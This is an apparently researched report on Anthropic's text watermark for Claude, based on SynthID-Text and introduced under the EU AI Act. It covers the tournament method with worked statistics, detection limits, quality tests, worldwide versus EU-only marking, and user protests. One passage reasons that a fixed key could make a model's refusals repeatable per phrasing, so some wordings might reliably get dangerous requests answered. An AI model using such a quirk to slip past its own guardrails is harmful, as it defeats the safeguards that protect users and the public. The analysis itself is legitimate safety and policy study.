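In July 2025, Anthropic gave broader reasons for its decision to sign a separate EU code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. This voluntary code is for developers of models like those behind Claude, and covers documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. Anthropic argued that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which the company had long supported. It also connected the safety requirements to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it already used to manage catastrophic risks.

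The two codes have much the same legal function: each gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with duties that apply whether or not they sign. The difference in Anthropic's explanations therefore probably comes from the codes' contents. Much of the 2025 safety chapter resembled work that Anthropic was already doing and had recommended to others, whereas watermarking Claude's text was new. Google DeepMind had published its watermarking method in 2024, but Anthropic released its first watermarked model only after the European duty had begun to apply.

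That delay supports the compliance explanation, but it does not prove that Anthropic was indifferent to marking. A developer that is the only one to watermark its text may lose customers who don't want their use of AI detected, so a company could think watermarks useful and still wait for a rule that applied to everyone. Anthropic hinted at this concern in its August post, when it assured users that watermarking "won't be specific to Claude" and that other major developers had signed the same code.

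## How the watermark is put into Claude's text

The code requires a watermark in longer chat text but lets each signatory choose the method. Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind had published in 2024 and was already using in its chatbot Gemini. SynthID-Text changes only the last step in writing each word, when the system picks one from the model's list of likely words, and does not affect the model's training.

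### Aaronson's proposal

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson developed the idea behind the method before ChatGPT was released, during a year's leave at OpenAI. He explained it in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022).

Language models use random numbers to choose between likely next tokens. Aaronson proposed replacing them with pseudorandom numbers, which come from a secret key but look random to anybody who doesn't have it. In the simplest case, several tokens are equally likely, and the system picks the one with the highest score, computed from the key. Somebody who has the key can later add up the scores of a text's tokens and see that the total is too high to be a coincidence.

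Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. He thought watermarking might become an industry standard if it was cheap and didn't harm quality. OpenAI decided not to release its version. Anthropic credits Aaronson's proposal as the origin of the family of methods that includes its watermark.

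*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) kept the keyed randomness but used it in a new way, to run a tournament between candidate words.

### The tournament

Take Anthropic's sentence about the weather, "The weather today was cold and", and suppose that each word is one token. SynthID-Text chooses the next word in four steps:

1. **Make a seed.** The system combines the secret key with the last few tokens and scrambles them into a number, the seed. Dathathri and colleagues used four tokens, here "today was cold and". The same key and the same four tokens always give the same seed, while different tokens give an unrelated one.
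2. **Score the words.** The seed gives every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if the system had tossed a coin for each. Every round of the tournament has its own set of scores.
3. **Draw the candidates.** The system draws candidates at random, using the model's own probabilities. "Overcast" and "grey" will come up often, perhaps several times each, and "sugary" almost never.
4. **Play the rounds.** The candidates meet in pairs. The word with the higher score advances, a coin toss settles ties, and the last word left goes into the text.

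A three-round tournament needs eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would require drawing more than a billion candidates. Software can instead calculate the tournament's outcome from the probabilities. In their test on a small model, this slowed text generation by 0.57%.

When the same four tokens appear a second time in an answer, the system uses ordinary randomness to choose the next word. Reusing the seed would favour the same word as before, and the text could get stuck in a loop.

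To check a text, the detector needs the key but not the language model. It goes through the text token by token, recomputes each seed from the preceding four tokens, and looks up the scores of the token that follows, then averages all the scores. A person who has never seen the key will pick words that score 1 about half the time, so ordinary text averages close to 0.5, while watermarked text averages higher.

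### One round in numbers

A simplified tournament shows where the extra score comes from. Suppose it has one round with two candidates, and the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of 0.5 each. The two words can have four combinations of scores, all equally likely.

| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Chance that "overcast" wins | Expected score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
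| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **Average** | | **0.5** | **0.625** |

When "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" loses only if both candidates are "grey", which has a probability of 0.25. When the scores are reversed, "overcast" wins with a probability of 0.25. Averaged over all possible keys, "overcast" wins half the time, as it would without a watermark, but the winner's expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

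This also works for unequal probabilities. If "overcast" has a probability of 0.9, both candidates are "overcast" in 81% of cases, and the word wins automatically. The candidates differ in another 18%, and "overcast" wins half of those because the key is equally likely to favour either word. Its total is therefore 90%, the same as its original probability. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates DeepMind's theorem that this holds for any probabilities and any number of rounds, provided each match has two candidates. This averaging does not require a new key for every word, since the seed changes with the preceding tokens.

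The extra score depends on how often the candidates differ. Let c be the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible words, which is the chance that both candidates are the same word. If they are the same, the key has nothing to decide and the expected score is 1/2. If they differ, the winner scores 0 only when both words do, so its expected score is 3/4. The general form is therefore:

Expected score = c × 1/2 + (1 − c) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1 − c)/4

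With two equally likely words, c is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.625 again. When the model gives the next word a probability of 1, c is 1 and the watermark disappears.

One token can't show whether text is watermarked, because half of all tokens score 1 by chance. Over n tokens, unmarked text scores about 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The watermark raises the average by (1 − c)/4, so the signal is √n × (1 − c)/2 standard deviations. The last column below assumes a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, which is about 2.3 standard deviations above 0.5.

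| Length of text | c at every token | Signal, in standard deviations | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.5 | 3.5 | About 89% |
| 50 tokens | 0.5 | 1.8 | About 28% |
| 200 tokens | 0.9 | 0.7 | About 5% |

The signal grows with the square root of the length, so doubling the signal takes four times as much text. With c at 0.9, a text would need 5,000 tokens to match the signal in the first row.

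These figures are simplified, because in real text c changes at every token and SynthID-Text plays many rounds. Each extra round adds evidence, but less than the one before. In the example, a second round would have an expected score of about 0.609, down from 0.625, because the first round has already made one of the words more likely. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) shows mathematically that all existing non-distorting layered watermarks lose strength in the same way. A detector can allow for this by giving later rounds less weight, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains.

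### Why some texts carry a weak mark

Most of the weaknesses that Anthropic acknowledges come from the two quantities in the formula, length and freedom of choice. A 50-token reply has half the signal of a 200-token one. Anthropic watermarks short replies too, but a detector will often fail to find the watermark in them.

Factual text leaves less choice of words. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work breaks off after "Principia". Only "Mathematica" is right, so c is close to 1 and the key has almost no effect on which word is chosen. A page of names, dates and titles contains many such words.

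Suppose a user asks Claude to proofread a 200-token letter, and Claude copies all but ten tokens. If it has two equally good options for each of those ten, the same simplified calculation gives a signal of about 0.2 standard deviations, which is far too weak to detect. This is consistent with Article 50(2), which exempts standard editing.

Code has to be exact in many places, so it generally contains less of the watermark than prose. Anthropic expects to find the watermark mainly where a choice is arbitrary, for example in comments.

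In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) measured these differences with the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, and it detected 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. It did little better than guessing on code, where 25% to 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues treat code as subject to the same legal duty as other text, but the European Commission's guidelines exempt it, so this weakness probably matters less for compliance than the paper suggests.

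The 39% is far below the 89% in the simplified example, presumably because real prose rarely offers a free choice between two words at every step. The 39% may underestimate what Anthropic can do, because Nemecek and colleagues used the simplest detector, a plain average, and a detector trained on examples performs better. But Dathathri and colleagues point out that the choice of next word tends to be less random in larger or more advanced models. Claude is far more capable than either model in the test, so the key may well have less influence on its choice of words.

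The settings that developers can change on some older models also affect how much choice of words there is. A low "temperature", for example, concentrates the probability on the most likely words. On 3 December, Anthropic listed six older models whose watermark may be unreliable when developers change temperature or two related settings, which can exclude less likely words. Anthropic gives no reason, but a plausible one is that changing these settings can narrow the choice of words.

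Evidence is mixed on whether watermarking works equally well across languages, which matters because Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text performed consistently across languages, but Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in 11 languages in which both text quality and detection varied. No developer has published results by language for a deployed watermark.

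Heavy rewriting weakens the mark in any kind of text. OpenAI found in its own tests that editing can weaken its text watermark too, according to Southern (2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*).

### What a detector result can prove

A high score means Claude was probably involved at some point, but it can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. Anthropic marks translations, for example, because Claude chooses every word, although the Commission exempts them from marking. If a historian writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the English version will carry the watermark even though every idea in it is the historian's.

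A low score proves even less, because the text may be too short or too factual for a watermark to be detected, it may come from a Claude model that had no watermark at the time, or another company's AI may have written it with a different key or none.

The share of accusations that are false also depends on how many of the texts Claude wrote. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of which Claude wrote. At the error rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured for 200 tokens, the detector would find 39 of the 100 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so almost a fifth of the accusations would be false. Full-length essays and a better detector should improve these numbers considerably, but nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much, because the company has not published its error rates.

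A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer writers but miss more of Claude's text. Alternatively, a detector can return no verdict when the evidence is unclear, which Dathathri and colleagues tested.

The best-performing detector for SynthID-Text is trained on watermarked and unwatermarked examples, and each configuration of the watermark needs its own detector, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*. *TextSeal* (2026) instead uses a conventional statistical test, on the grounds that a false positive in legal or regulatory use can amount to a wrongful accusation. Such a test can come with a mathematical guarantee on its false-positive rate.

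Most people cannot yet run any of these checks on Claude's text. In December, Anthropic still restricted its text detector to selected organisations, including some businesses that must verify marks on their own output. Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule* that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

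### What Anthropic has not disclosed

The published SynthID-Text method has many adjustable parts, so calling the watermark "a version of" it leaves many details unspecified. Anthropic has disclosed that its key works together with "a few words that come before", which matches the general design but doesn't specify how many words.

| Undisclosed detail | In the published method | Why it matters |
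|---|---|---|
| Number of preceding tokens | 4 in the main experiments | Determines how often the same seed comes up again |
| Number of rounds | Usually 30 | Affects the strength of the signal |
| Candidates per match | 2, or more for a stronger mark | With more than 2, the word probabilities change |
| Cut-off for predictable text | None in the basic method | Could switch the watermark off for much code |
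| Number of keys and who has which | One key in the basic description | A separate key for each customer could identify the source |
| Detector and its threshold | Several options | Determines how many texts it flags wrongly |

Outsiders cannot confirm Anthropic's assurance that nobody can trace the watermark to a user, because text made with one shared key looks the same as text made with thousands of separate keys. Nemecek and colleagues argue that only an independent audit of the keys could settle the question. They also argue that Anthropic could publish the watermark's strength and any cut-off without revealing the key or making the watermark easier to remove.

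Outsiders can look for traces of the watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, asked Claude models to write a forty-digit number and then pick one of four fruits, changing only the number's last digit. A watermark that depends on the preceding tokens would make a model favor different fruits after different digits, such as kiwis after one and limes after another. Without a watermark, the last digit should have little effect on the choice.

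The share of Fable 5.1's answers that named its most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. The equivalent share varied by 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 points on Sonnet 5, neither of which had a watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance.

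A second test in November was more convincing. By then Anthropic had added the watermark to Sonnet 5, and the variation on that model had risen from 12 points to 47, in a pattern very similar to Fable's and without any refusals. This is good evidence that the watermark is real and that the two models share a key. The change on Sonnet 5 is stronger evidence than the size of the effect on Fable, because an open model without a watermark varied by 59 points in the same kind of test.

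The test still detected no watermark in Haiku 4.5 in November. That result was correct if, as the 10 November version of Anthropic's help page appears to show, Haiku 4.5 was one of four models that did not yet have a text watermark. Desyatirikov understood that the model had the watermark by then and could not explain the result.

### Whether the watermark makes writing worse

Many of the users who protested in August believed that the watermark would spoil Claude's writing. They argued that a watermark influences word choice and therefore makes the text worse by definition, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), which cites a Euractiv report.

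Two of the experts who led the drafting of the code's provider section rejected this. Kalina Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers. Dino Pedreschi agreed with her. Both were defending their own work, so their assurances alone are weak evidence.

The critics' argument fails for a two-candidate tournament because it wrongly assumes that the watermark replaces the word the model would have chosen with a worse one. Without a watermark, a random number would have decided between "overcast" and "grey" anyway, and on average the tournament leaves their chances unchanged. The argument is much stronger against watermarks that raise the probability of favoured words. SynthID-Text has a setting that does this by using more than two candidates per match, which makes the watermark easier to detect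 but somewhat reduces the text's quality. Anthropic says its watermark changes only the source of the randomness, which fits the two-candidate version, but it has not published the setting.

Bontcheva's concession about short texts is odd for the same reason. The two-candidate tournament preserves the probabilities at every token, so it should harm a short text no more than a long one. She may have had other kinds of watermark in mind. If her point does apply to Claude, it applies to the short replies that Anthropic marks even though the code doesn't require it to.

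In the largest test of quality, Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of Gemini users' queries to a watermarked version of the model and an equal number to the ordinary version, and analysed about 20 million responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by only 0.01% and 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked version, but neither was statistically significant, so a large loss of quality is very unlikely. However, the test counted only users who rated a response, and someone who found an answer slightly clumsy probably wouldn't have rated it.

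The same researchers also had people compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. The raters had no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The answers came from Gemma 7B, a small open model, and both experiments used the two-candidate setting.

Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect of the watermark on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it has not published any numbers or a description of the tests.

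Nemecek and colleagues provide the most useful independent check. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated one answer with the watermark and one without, using the same starting point for the random numbers, and then a second unmarked answer from a different starting point. Comparing the two unmarked answers showed how much ordinary answers differ by chance. On prose, the marked and unmarked answers differed no more than that. An AI judge called most pairs a tie, and the marked answers' overall win rate was 50.1% on one model and 51.5% on the other.

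On 364 programming problems, Gemma's success rate was 61.4% without the watermark and 61.8% with it. Llama's fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. In theory, the watermark causes no loss on average over many keys, but a developer may use only one. Code also repeats many short sequences, so one unlucky seed could repeatedly do the same small damage. It is unknown whether anything similar happens with Claude. A cut-off for predictable text would reduce the risk.

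A fixed key also makes answers to the same prompt more alike, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who asks for a slogan in ten separate chats may get less variety than before, though each slogan is as good as ever. Ratings of single answers would not reveal this.

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, found that watermarking changed how truthful, safe and helpful seven models were, in ways that ordinary measures of text quality missed. They tested a method based on Aaronson's scheme, a relative of SynthID-Text, on models much smaller than the leading ones. In September, Hale (2026) reported on research that raised a similar concern in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*.

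A fixed key could plausibly have such an effect. Suppose a model refuses a certain dangerous request nine times out of ten. With ordinary randomness, every attempt has the same one-in-ten chance of getting an answer. With a fixed key, identical wording produces the same first seeds, so repeated attempts tend to have the same result, and for a few phrasings that result will be an answer. The average refusal rate across all phrasings need not change, so a test of average quality could miss the problem.

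Anthropic could answer most of these questions by releasing pairs of Claude's answers to the same prompts, one with the watermark and one without. Nemecek and colleagues think this would take the company very little effort, since it would only have to generate the answers with the watermark on and then off.

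## Why the watermark is not limited to Europe

In its August post, Anthropic said it was applying the watermark globally "at launch" because it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", meaning a way to apply it only to output connected with a given territory, such as the EU. It said it would keep evaluating other approaches and share any updates. Anthropic did not explain what would make a method durable. The wording suggests that the company could think of ways to limit the watermark by region but did not expect them to keep working.

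On 3 December, Anthropic still promised to apply the watermark in every country where it offers Claude, and its help page listed no regional exception. OpenAI had announced in October that it would watermark ChatGPT's text for users in the EU, but Anthropic had not adopted a similar regional limit.

### Switching it on and off is easy

Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, wondered why Anthropic didn't watermark text for EU users only. He pointed out that the method works while the model is running and needs no retraining or separate model. He also understood Anthropic to say that EU law forced it to mark everyone's text. The company's claim was narrower, but his technical point is right.

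The watermark replaces the random numbers that decide between likely words, so the same model could use the secret key for one request and ordinary random numbers for the next. Google did something similar when it tested SynthID-Text on a share of Gemini's traffic. Anthropic added the watermark to models that had run without it for months.

Anthropic says on its help page that it applies the watermark "at the model level", which presumably means in the software that runs the model for all its products, rather than in the trained model itself. The European Commission distinguishes between marks that a provider adds in the model, in the process of running it, and in the finished output. SynthID-Text belongs to the second group.

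Some developers can already weaken the watermark on individual requests by changing the randomness settings on older models. In the October email that Cornelißen describes, Anthropic advised customers who rely on the watermark for compliance not to change those settings. An official on/off setting would probably be simple to build, but knowing when to use it would be hard.

### Four ways to decide which text to mark

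Suppose an outdoor clothing company in Denver uses Claude through Amazon's cloud to write product descriptions in French for customers in France. The company intends people in the EU to read the text, so the Act applies even under the recital's narrower wording. If the company built its own writing tool on Claude, it may well be the provider that must mark the text, and it would rely on Anthropic's watermark to do so.

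| Basis for the decision | What it shows in this case | Would the text get a watermark? |
|---|---|---|
| Account country or IP address | The United States | No |
| Server region | The United States, or anywhere if the company allows global routing | No, or only by chance |
| Customer's declaration | France, if the company answers correctly | Yes, but not if it declared the text for America and reused it later |
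| Where people read the text | France | Yes, but nobody can be sure of this when Claude writes it |

An account's country and an IP address can indicate where the customer is, but not where the reader is, and they can be wrong even about the customer. A request that comes through the Denver company's software may show only the location of its server, although the person typing is a freelancer in Lyon. A European who wants unmarked text could use a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. One answer can also have readers in several countries, as when Claude replies in a Slack channel shared by colleagues in Boston and Berlin.

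OpenAI nevertheless uses the user's location to decide which text to mark in its own apps. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reported that the company would mark text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its programming tool, for eligible users in the EU. Text that someone in the United States writes with ChatGPT and sends to a client in Milan would therefore not be marked. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls the approach phased, so the company may not consider this limit final.

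Server region is a worse guide, because companies choose where to run a model based on cost, speed and data protection. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, Amazon's cloud customers can keep a request in one region, keep it within a wider geography such as the United States, or let it run anywhere. If watermarking depended on server region and the Denver company chose the United States, its French text would have no watermark. With global routing, the company might get marked text from a server in Frankfurt one day and unmarked text from Ohio the next.

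Customers on Anthropic's developer platform can pay 10% more to have Claude run only in the United States. If the watermark depended on server location and American servers produced unmarked text, customers, perhaps including those in Europe, could also pay this surcharge to avoid the watermark.

A declaration by the customer works much better in this example, because the Denver company knows it is writing for France and Anthropic may not. OpenAI uses this method for developers, who can opt in to the watermark wherever they are. The method suits the law fairly well, because a company that builds its own system on somebody else's model has its own duty to mark.

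But the company can only declare what it knows at the time. Suppose in March it asks for English descriptions for American shoppers and declines the watermark. In September it starts selling to Ireland and shows Irish shoppers the same pages. The declaration was honest, yet people in the EU are now reading unmarked text. A system that marks everything unless the customer opts out would mark text for companies that had never heard of the rule, but these pages would still be unmarked because the company had opted out.

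Anthropic could require customers who opt out to promise not to use the text in the EU. It would then have a claim against a customer who broke the promise, but perhaps not a defence against the regulator, because the Commission's exception for unauthorised use does not cover Claude.

The reader's location fits the purpose of the law best, because the rule is meant to help people who come across AI-generated content. Somebody answered Raschka's question by pointing out that Anthropic can't know where a text will end up when Claude generates it. The text's language is only a hint, because people read French in Montreal and Dakar as well as Paris, and English almost everywhere. A prompt that mentions French customers is a better clue, but users often don't say who will read the text.

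The guidelines allow marking after generation, so a company could in principle add the mark later, when it publishes a text in Europe. But adding this kind of watermark to finished plain text would change some of the words, perhaps after an editor had approved them. It would also depend on every publisher remembering to do it, and text that people send by email would go unmarked.

Raschka had a different objection, based on an analogy with medicine. A drug manufacturer can sell a medicine in America even though somebody might export it to Europe, where it is not approved, and he thought the exporter should be responsible. Lawmakers could have taken that approach to AI text, but someone who brings an ordinary product description into the EU usually has no labelling duty under Article 50(4), so if the provider leaves out the mark, nobody else has to add it. The analogy works better for the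 Denver company, which may be both the provider of its writing tool and the exporter of the text.

### Claude's existing regional controls

Anthropic already offers Claude only in certain countries, so it must have some way of telling roughly where customers are. A customer's rough location may be enough to decide who can open an account, but it does not show where the customer's text will go.

Anthropic's developer platform has more precise controls. *Data residency* describes a setting for Claude 4.6 and later models that determines where the model runs for each request, with "us" and "global" as the options. An administrator can restrict a whole workspace to the United States, and each response includes the location where the model ran. A separate setting controls where Anthropic stores data, but its only option is the United States. As of late November, neither setting had an EU option.

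Anthropic says that organisations on Enterprise plans with usage-based billing can also restrict data processing in the Claude apps to the United States. The restriction does not cover connected services such as Slack or Google Drive, which may process data elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* advertises regional data residency and processing, and Claude's availability on the major cloud platforms. A customer that needs processing in Europe would apparently have to use one of those platforms, because Anthropic's own setting does not offer Europe as an option. AWS recommends its geographic routing for complying with rules such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

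These controls work because Anthropic or its cloud partner knows where its own servers are, but they do not restrict where the customer sends the answer afterward. A bank in Chicago could pay for processing only in the United States and then email the result to Paris without violating the setting. Anthropic could probably use the same workspace controls to record a customer's choice about the watermark, but the record would be no more reliable than the customer's knowledge of where the text was going.

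### What the law would allow

Paragraph 10 of the guidelines leaves open whether the duty covers text that a non-European user makes with a system also sold in the EU. Whether Anthropic may limit the watermark to Europe depends on the answer.

On a broad reading of the EU AI Act, any system that a company puts on the EU market has to mark its output, whoever uses it. In paragraph 11, the European Commission requires providers to build transparency into a system's design and maintain it throughout the system's life, "irrespective of who the deployers or other users of the system are". The exception for incidental use also supports this reading, because it covers only systems that are not on the EU market. If the broad reading is right, Anthropic couldn't switch off the watermark for a user in Chicago even if it knew that the text would stay there.

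The narrow reading relies on the Act's purpose, which is to regulate AI in the Union. Paragraph 11 refers to outputs "in scope" and to the system "as placed on the market", which could support the argument that the duty does not cover supplying Claude to someone in Chicago. Article 2(1)(c) would still cover the text Claude produces there if people then use it in the EU.

| Text that an American user makes with Claude | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
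|---|---|---|
| Memo that stays in Chicago | No mark required | Mark required |
| Letter to a client in Lyon | Mark required | Mark required |
| Product page for French customers | Mark required | Mark required |
| English article on a public website | Mark probably required if European readers are foreseeable | Mark required |

The narrow reading is probably better for the memo, but it gives Anthropic less freedom than it first appears to. The company would still have to distinguish the memo from the letter, and it can't do that reliably with the information available at the moment of writing.

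Public websites make it harder to limit the watermark to Europe. In paragraph 13, which concerns deployers, the Commission counts posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet as foreseeable use in the EU. It does not apply that example to providers of text systems. If a regulator did, a lot of English text published in America would need a mark even on the narrow reading.

If a provider failed to mark such text, the argument that it was not technically feasible to find out the text's destination seems weak. The provider could mark everything without knowing the destination, and Anthropic has shown that this is possible. Cost is not much of an excuse either, because Anthropic says the watermark adds almost none.

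OpenAI evidently thinks it can defend a narrower approach under the same law, at least as a first step. The AI Office might accept a reasonable effort to identify European users, even if some unmarked text still crosses the border. A company that watermarks everything does not have to rely on that leniency.

Anthropic could try to avoid the problem by selling a separate version of Claude only outside the EU. The exception for incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use might then apply to that version. The regulator could reply that it was the same system under a different name, especially if it had the same model and features. Even if the regulator accepted that the versions were separate systems, the Denver company's French product text would still be covered, because its use in Europe is deliberate.

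### Other explanations for worldwide marking

The only reason Anthropic has given publicly is that it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. Other motives may have contributed, but they can only be inferred from the law and the company's actions.

Legal caution is the most plausible explanation. Adding an unnecessary mark takes little computing, but omitting a required one could expose Anthropic to an investigation and a large fine. Stanciuc contrasts worldwide marking with a separate compliant product for Europe, which would leave Anthropic defending the boundary between its European and non-European products. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI faces the same maximum percentage fine and chose differently. The two companies may disagree about how strict the regulator will be, or about how many customers outside Europe would object to a watermark.

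Running one version of Claude everywhere may also be simpler. Anthropic sells the same models through its own products and three cloud partners, and each has to implement the change. According to the October email, the watermark might reach older models on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers Claude, a few days late. Anthropic and its partners would also have to test and explain any option to turn the watermark off. But these systems already handle different settings for different requests, so simplicity better explains why Anthropic began with worldwide watermarking than why it would keep doing it permanently.

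Time pressure may have mattered more at the beginning. Article 50(2) began to apply on 2 August, and Anthropic launched its first watermarked models on 1 September. OpenAI announced its regional approach more than a month after that. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that developers could opt in immediately, but marking for EU users of ChatGPT and Codex was still weeks away. A shortage of time would fit Anthropic's words "at launch" and "yet", but this explanation becomes less convincing with each new model the company releases.

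Another possible motive is to make detection more useful. Suppose that 60% of Claude's longer texts come from customers outside the EU, and that the detector finds 80% of marked texts of that length. A newsroom could then identify 80% of Claude's longer texts with worldwide marking, but only 32% if Anthropic marked only text from EU customers. With EU-only marking, the newsroom could also conclude even less from a negative result, because it usually would not know where the author's account was. Anthropic has not given this advantage as a reason for worldwide marking, and its restrictions on access to the detector limit the advantage.

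Worldwide marking also helps business customers that sell in Europe. The Denver company gets marked text without having to learn about the rule or change its software. But an optional watermark would serve customers who know about the rule just as well, and customers with no European readers could leave it off. Helping businesses that sell in Europe is therefore a reason to make the watermark available everywhere, but not to make it compulsory.

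American law does not explain the text watermark. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in the same week as the EU rule, covers images, video and audio but not text, as Barnes & Thornburg point out. It applies to AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users worldwide. The act carries penalties of $5,000 per violation and may well have given Anthropic a separate reason to mark files outside Europe.

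A commitment to transparency probably played a smaller part. Anthropic does say on its help page that marks give readers useful context, which is true outside Europe too. But if it had wanted worldwide marking for its own sake, it would have had little reason to tell users that it lacked a durable way to limit the marking and was still looking at alternatives.

The stated reason is therefore credible if "durable" means that the method still works when text crosses a border. But Anthropic can't credibly claim to have no way of treating regions differently, since OpenAI's approach and Claude's own controls show that rough methods exist. Anthropic seems to have decided that marking too much was safer than marking too little. If it narrows the watermark, an opt-out for developers is probably the most likely first step, because many of them already have their own duty to mark and know better than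 Anthropic where they intend to publish.

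## What worldwide marking means for users outside the EU

A consultant in São Paulo who writes in Portuguese for Brazilian clients gets watermarked text from Claude, just as a user in Paris does. Claude adds no visible label, and the text copies and prints as before. She can't switch the watermark off, and nobody asked her to opt in, as GeekWire, an American technology news site, pointed out in August.

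The watermark doesn't change the rights of users outside the EU. Anthropic says it doesn't affect who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it, and that it contains nothing to identify the user. It also doesn't require users to tell anyone that they used Claude. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* explains to American businesses that laws generally don't require companies to disclose every use of AI.

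But someone else may later find out from the watermark that the consultant used AI. Until now, anyone who suspected a writer of using AI had only a hunch or a style detector as evidence. Whether the discovery would hurt the consultant depends on rules unrelated to the EU, such as a clause in her contract or an employer's policy. For a student, it would depend on the university's rules on cheating. A watermark added because of a European law could therefore be used as evidence in a Brazilian contract dispute.

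### Marks that the law does not require

United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes worldwide marking as Anthropic's choice, because the Act doesn't require the company to mark replies to users outside the EU. That is probably right, though the Act's wording leaves some doubt. Anthropic also marks text that would be exempt even inside the EU, as its help page lists no exceptions by task.

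| Text from Claude | Must Anthropic mark it for EU users? | Claude's watermark in practice |
|---|---|---|
| The user's text with grammar and spelling corrected | No | Only in the corrections, usually too few to detect in a short text |
| Translation of the user's text | No | Throughout, because Claude chooses every word |
| Summary, or a rewrite that changes style and meaning | Yes | Throughout |
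| Source code | No | Sparse, because most code has to be exact |
| Comments that are an integral part of the code | No | Wherever Claude has a choice of wording |
| Single words and captions | No | On, but the text is too short for detection |
| Internal technical documents | No, under strict conditions | As in other prose |

The gap between what the law requires and what Claude marks is widest for translations, because they are exempt but marked throughout. If a press office in Toronto drafts a release itself and has Claude translate it into Spanish, the Spanish version is marked. Axios raised this problem for communications teams.

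Proofreading attracted more attention. Stan (2026) argued in the Next Web article *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* that "the rule and the compliance are pulling in opposite directions". Anthropic marks a corrected email although the Act exempts grammar fixes, while a publisher can run an article written entirely by AI without a label if a named person signs it off. This comparison mixes two duties, since the article still needs the provider's invisible mark. But Stan was right that Anthropic marks edited text even where the Act exempts it. She attributed this to the design, writing that a watermark in the model cannot distinguish a full draft from a corrected comma.

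Anthropic answered this kind of objection a day later, saying that nearly all the words in a proofread text are the user's, so there may be too little of the watermark for a detector to find. GeekWire applied the same reasoning to Erick Erickson, an American radio host who had replaced the proofreading program Grammarly with Claude and complained that his own writing would now carry a mark. It concluded that if Claude fixes only his punctuation, a detector probably won't flag his writing.

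This answer is weaker for a book than for an email, because the signal grows with length if the rate of free choices stays the same. In the simplified one-round tournament, k free choices between two equally good words in a text of n tokens give a signal of k/(4√n) standard deviations. The 200-token letter with ten such choices had a signal of only about 0.2, and a detector needs about 2.3. If Claude proofreads a 100,000-token thesis (about 75,000 words) for a doctoral student in Nairobi at the same rate, it makes 5,000 free choices and the signal is about 4. A detector would very likely flag the thesis, although 95% of the tokens are the student's own.

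Real corrections leave less freedom than this because a misspelt word usually has one right spelling, so the true signal would be lower. The signal would also depend on how the university ran the test. If it checked ten chapters of equal length separately, each would give a signal of about 1.25, and most would pass.

United Nations University points out that if Claude only adds headings or converts a file, without regenerating the sentences, there may be no new text to watermark. Regenerating the document while tidying the prose does produce new text. A user who gets the finished document may not know which happened.

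### The protests of August 2026

Users started objecting as soon as the press reported on the help page. Slashdot relayed Forbes's description of a "firestorm on X", with people afraid that any AI-assisted writing would carry a permanent "scarlet letter".

The most detailed account of individual customers comes from Business Insider. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, names five people who had cancelled their subscriptions. Their reasons differed a good deal:

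- Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, worried about academic and professional settings with strict rules on AI. He feared a mark on original work that Claude had only translated, spell-checked or lightly summarised.
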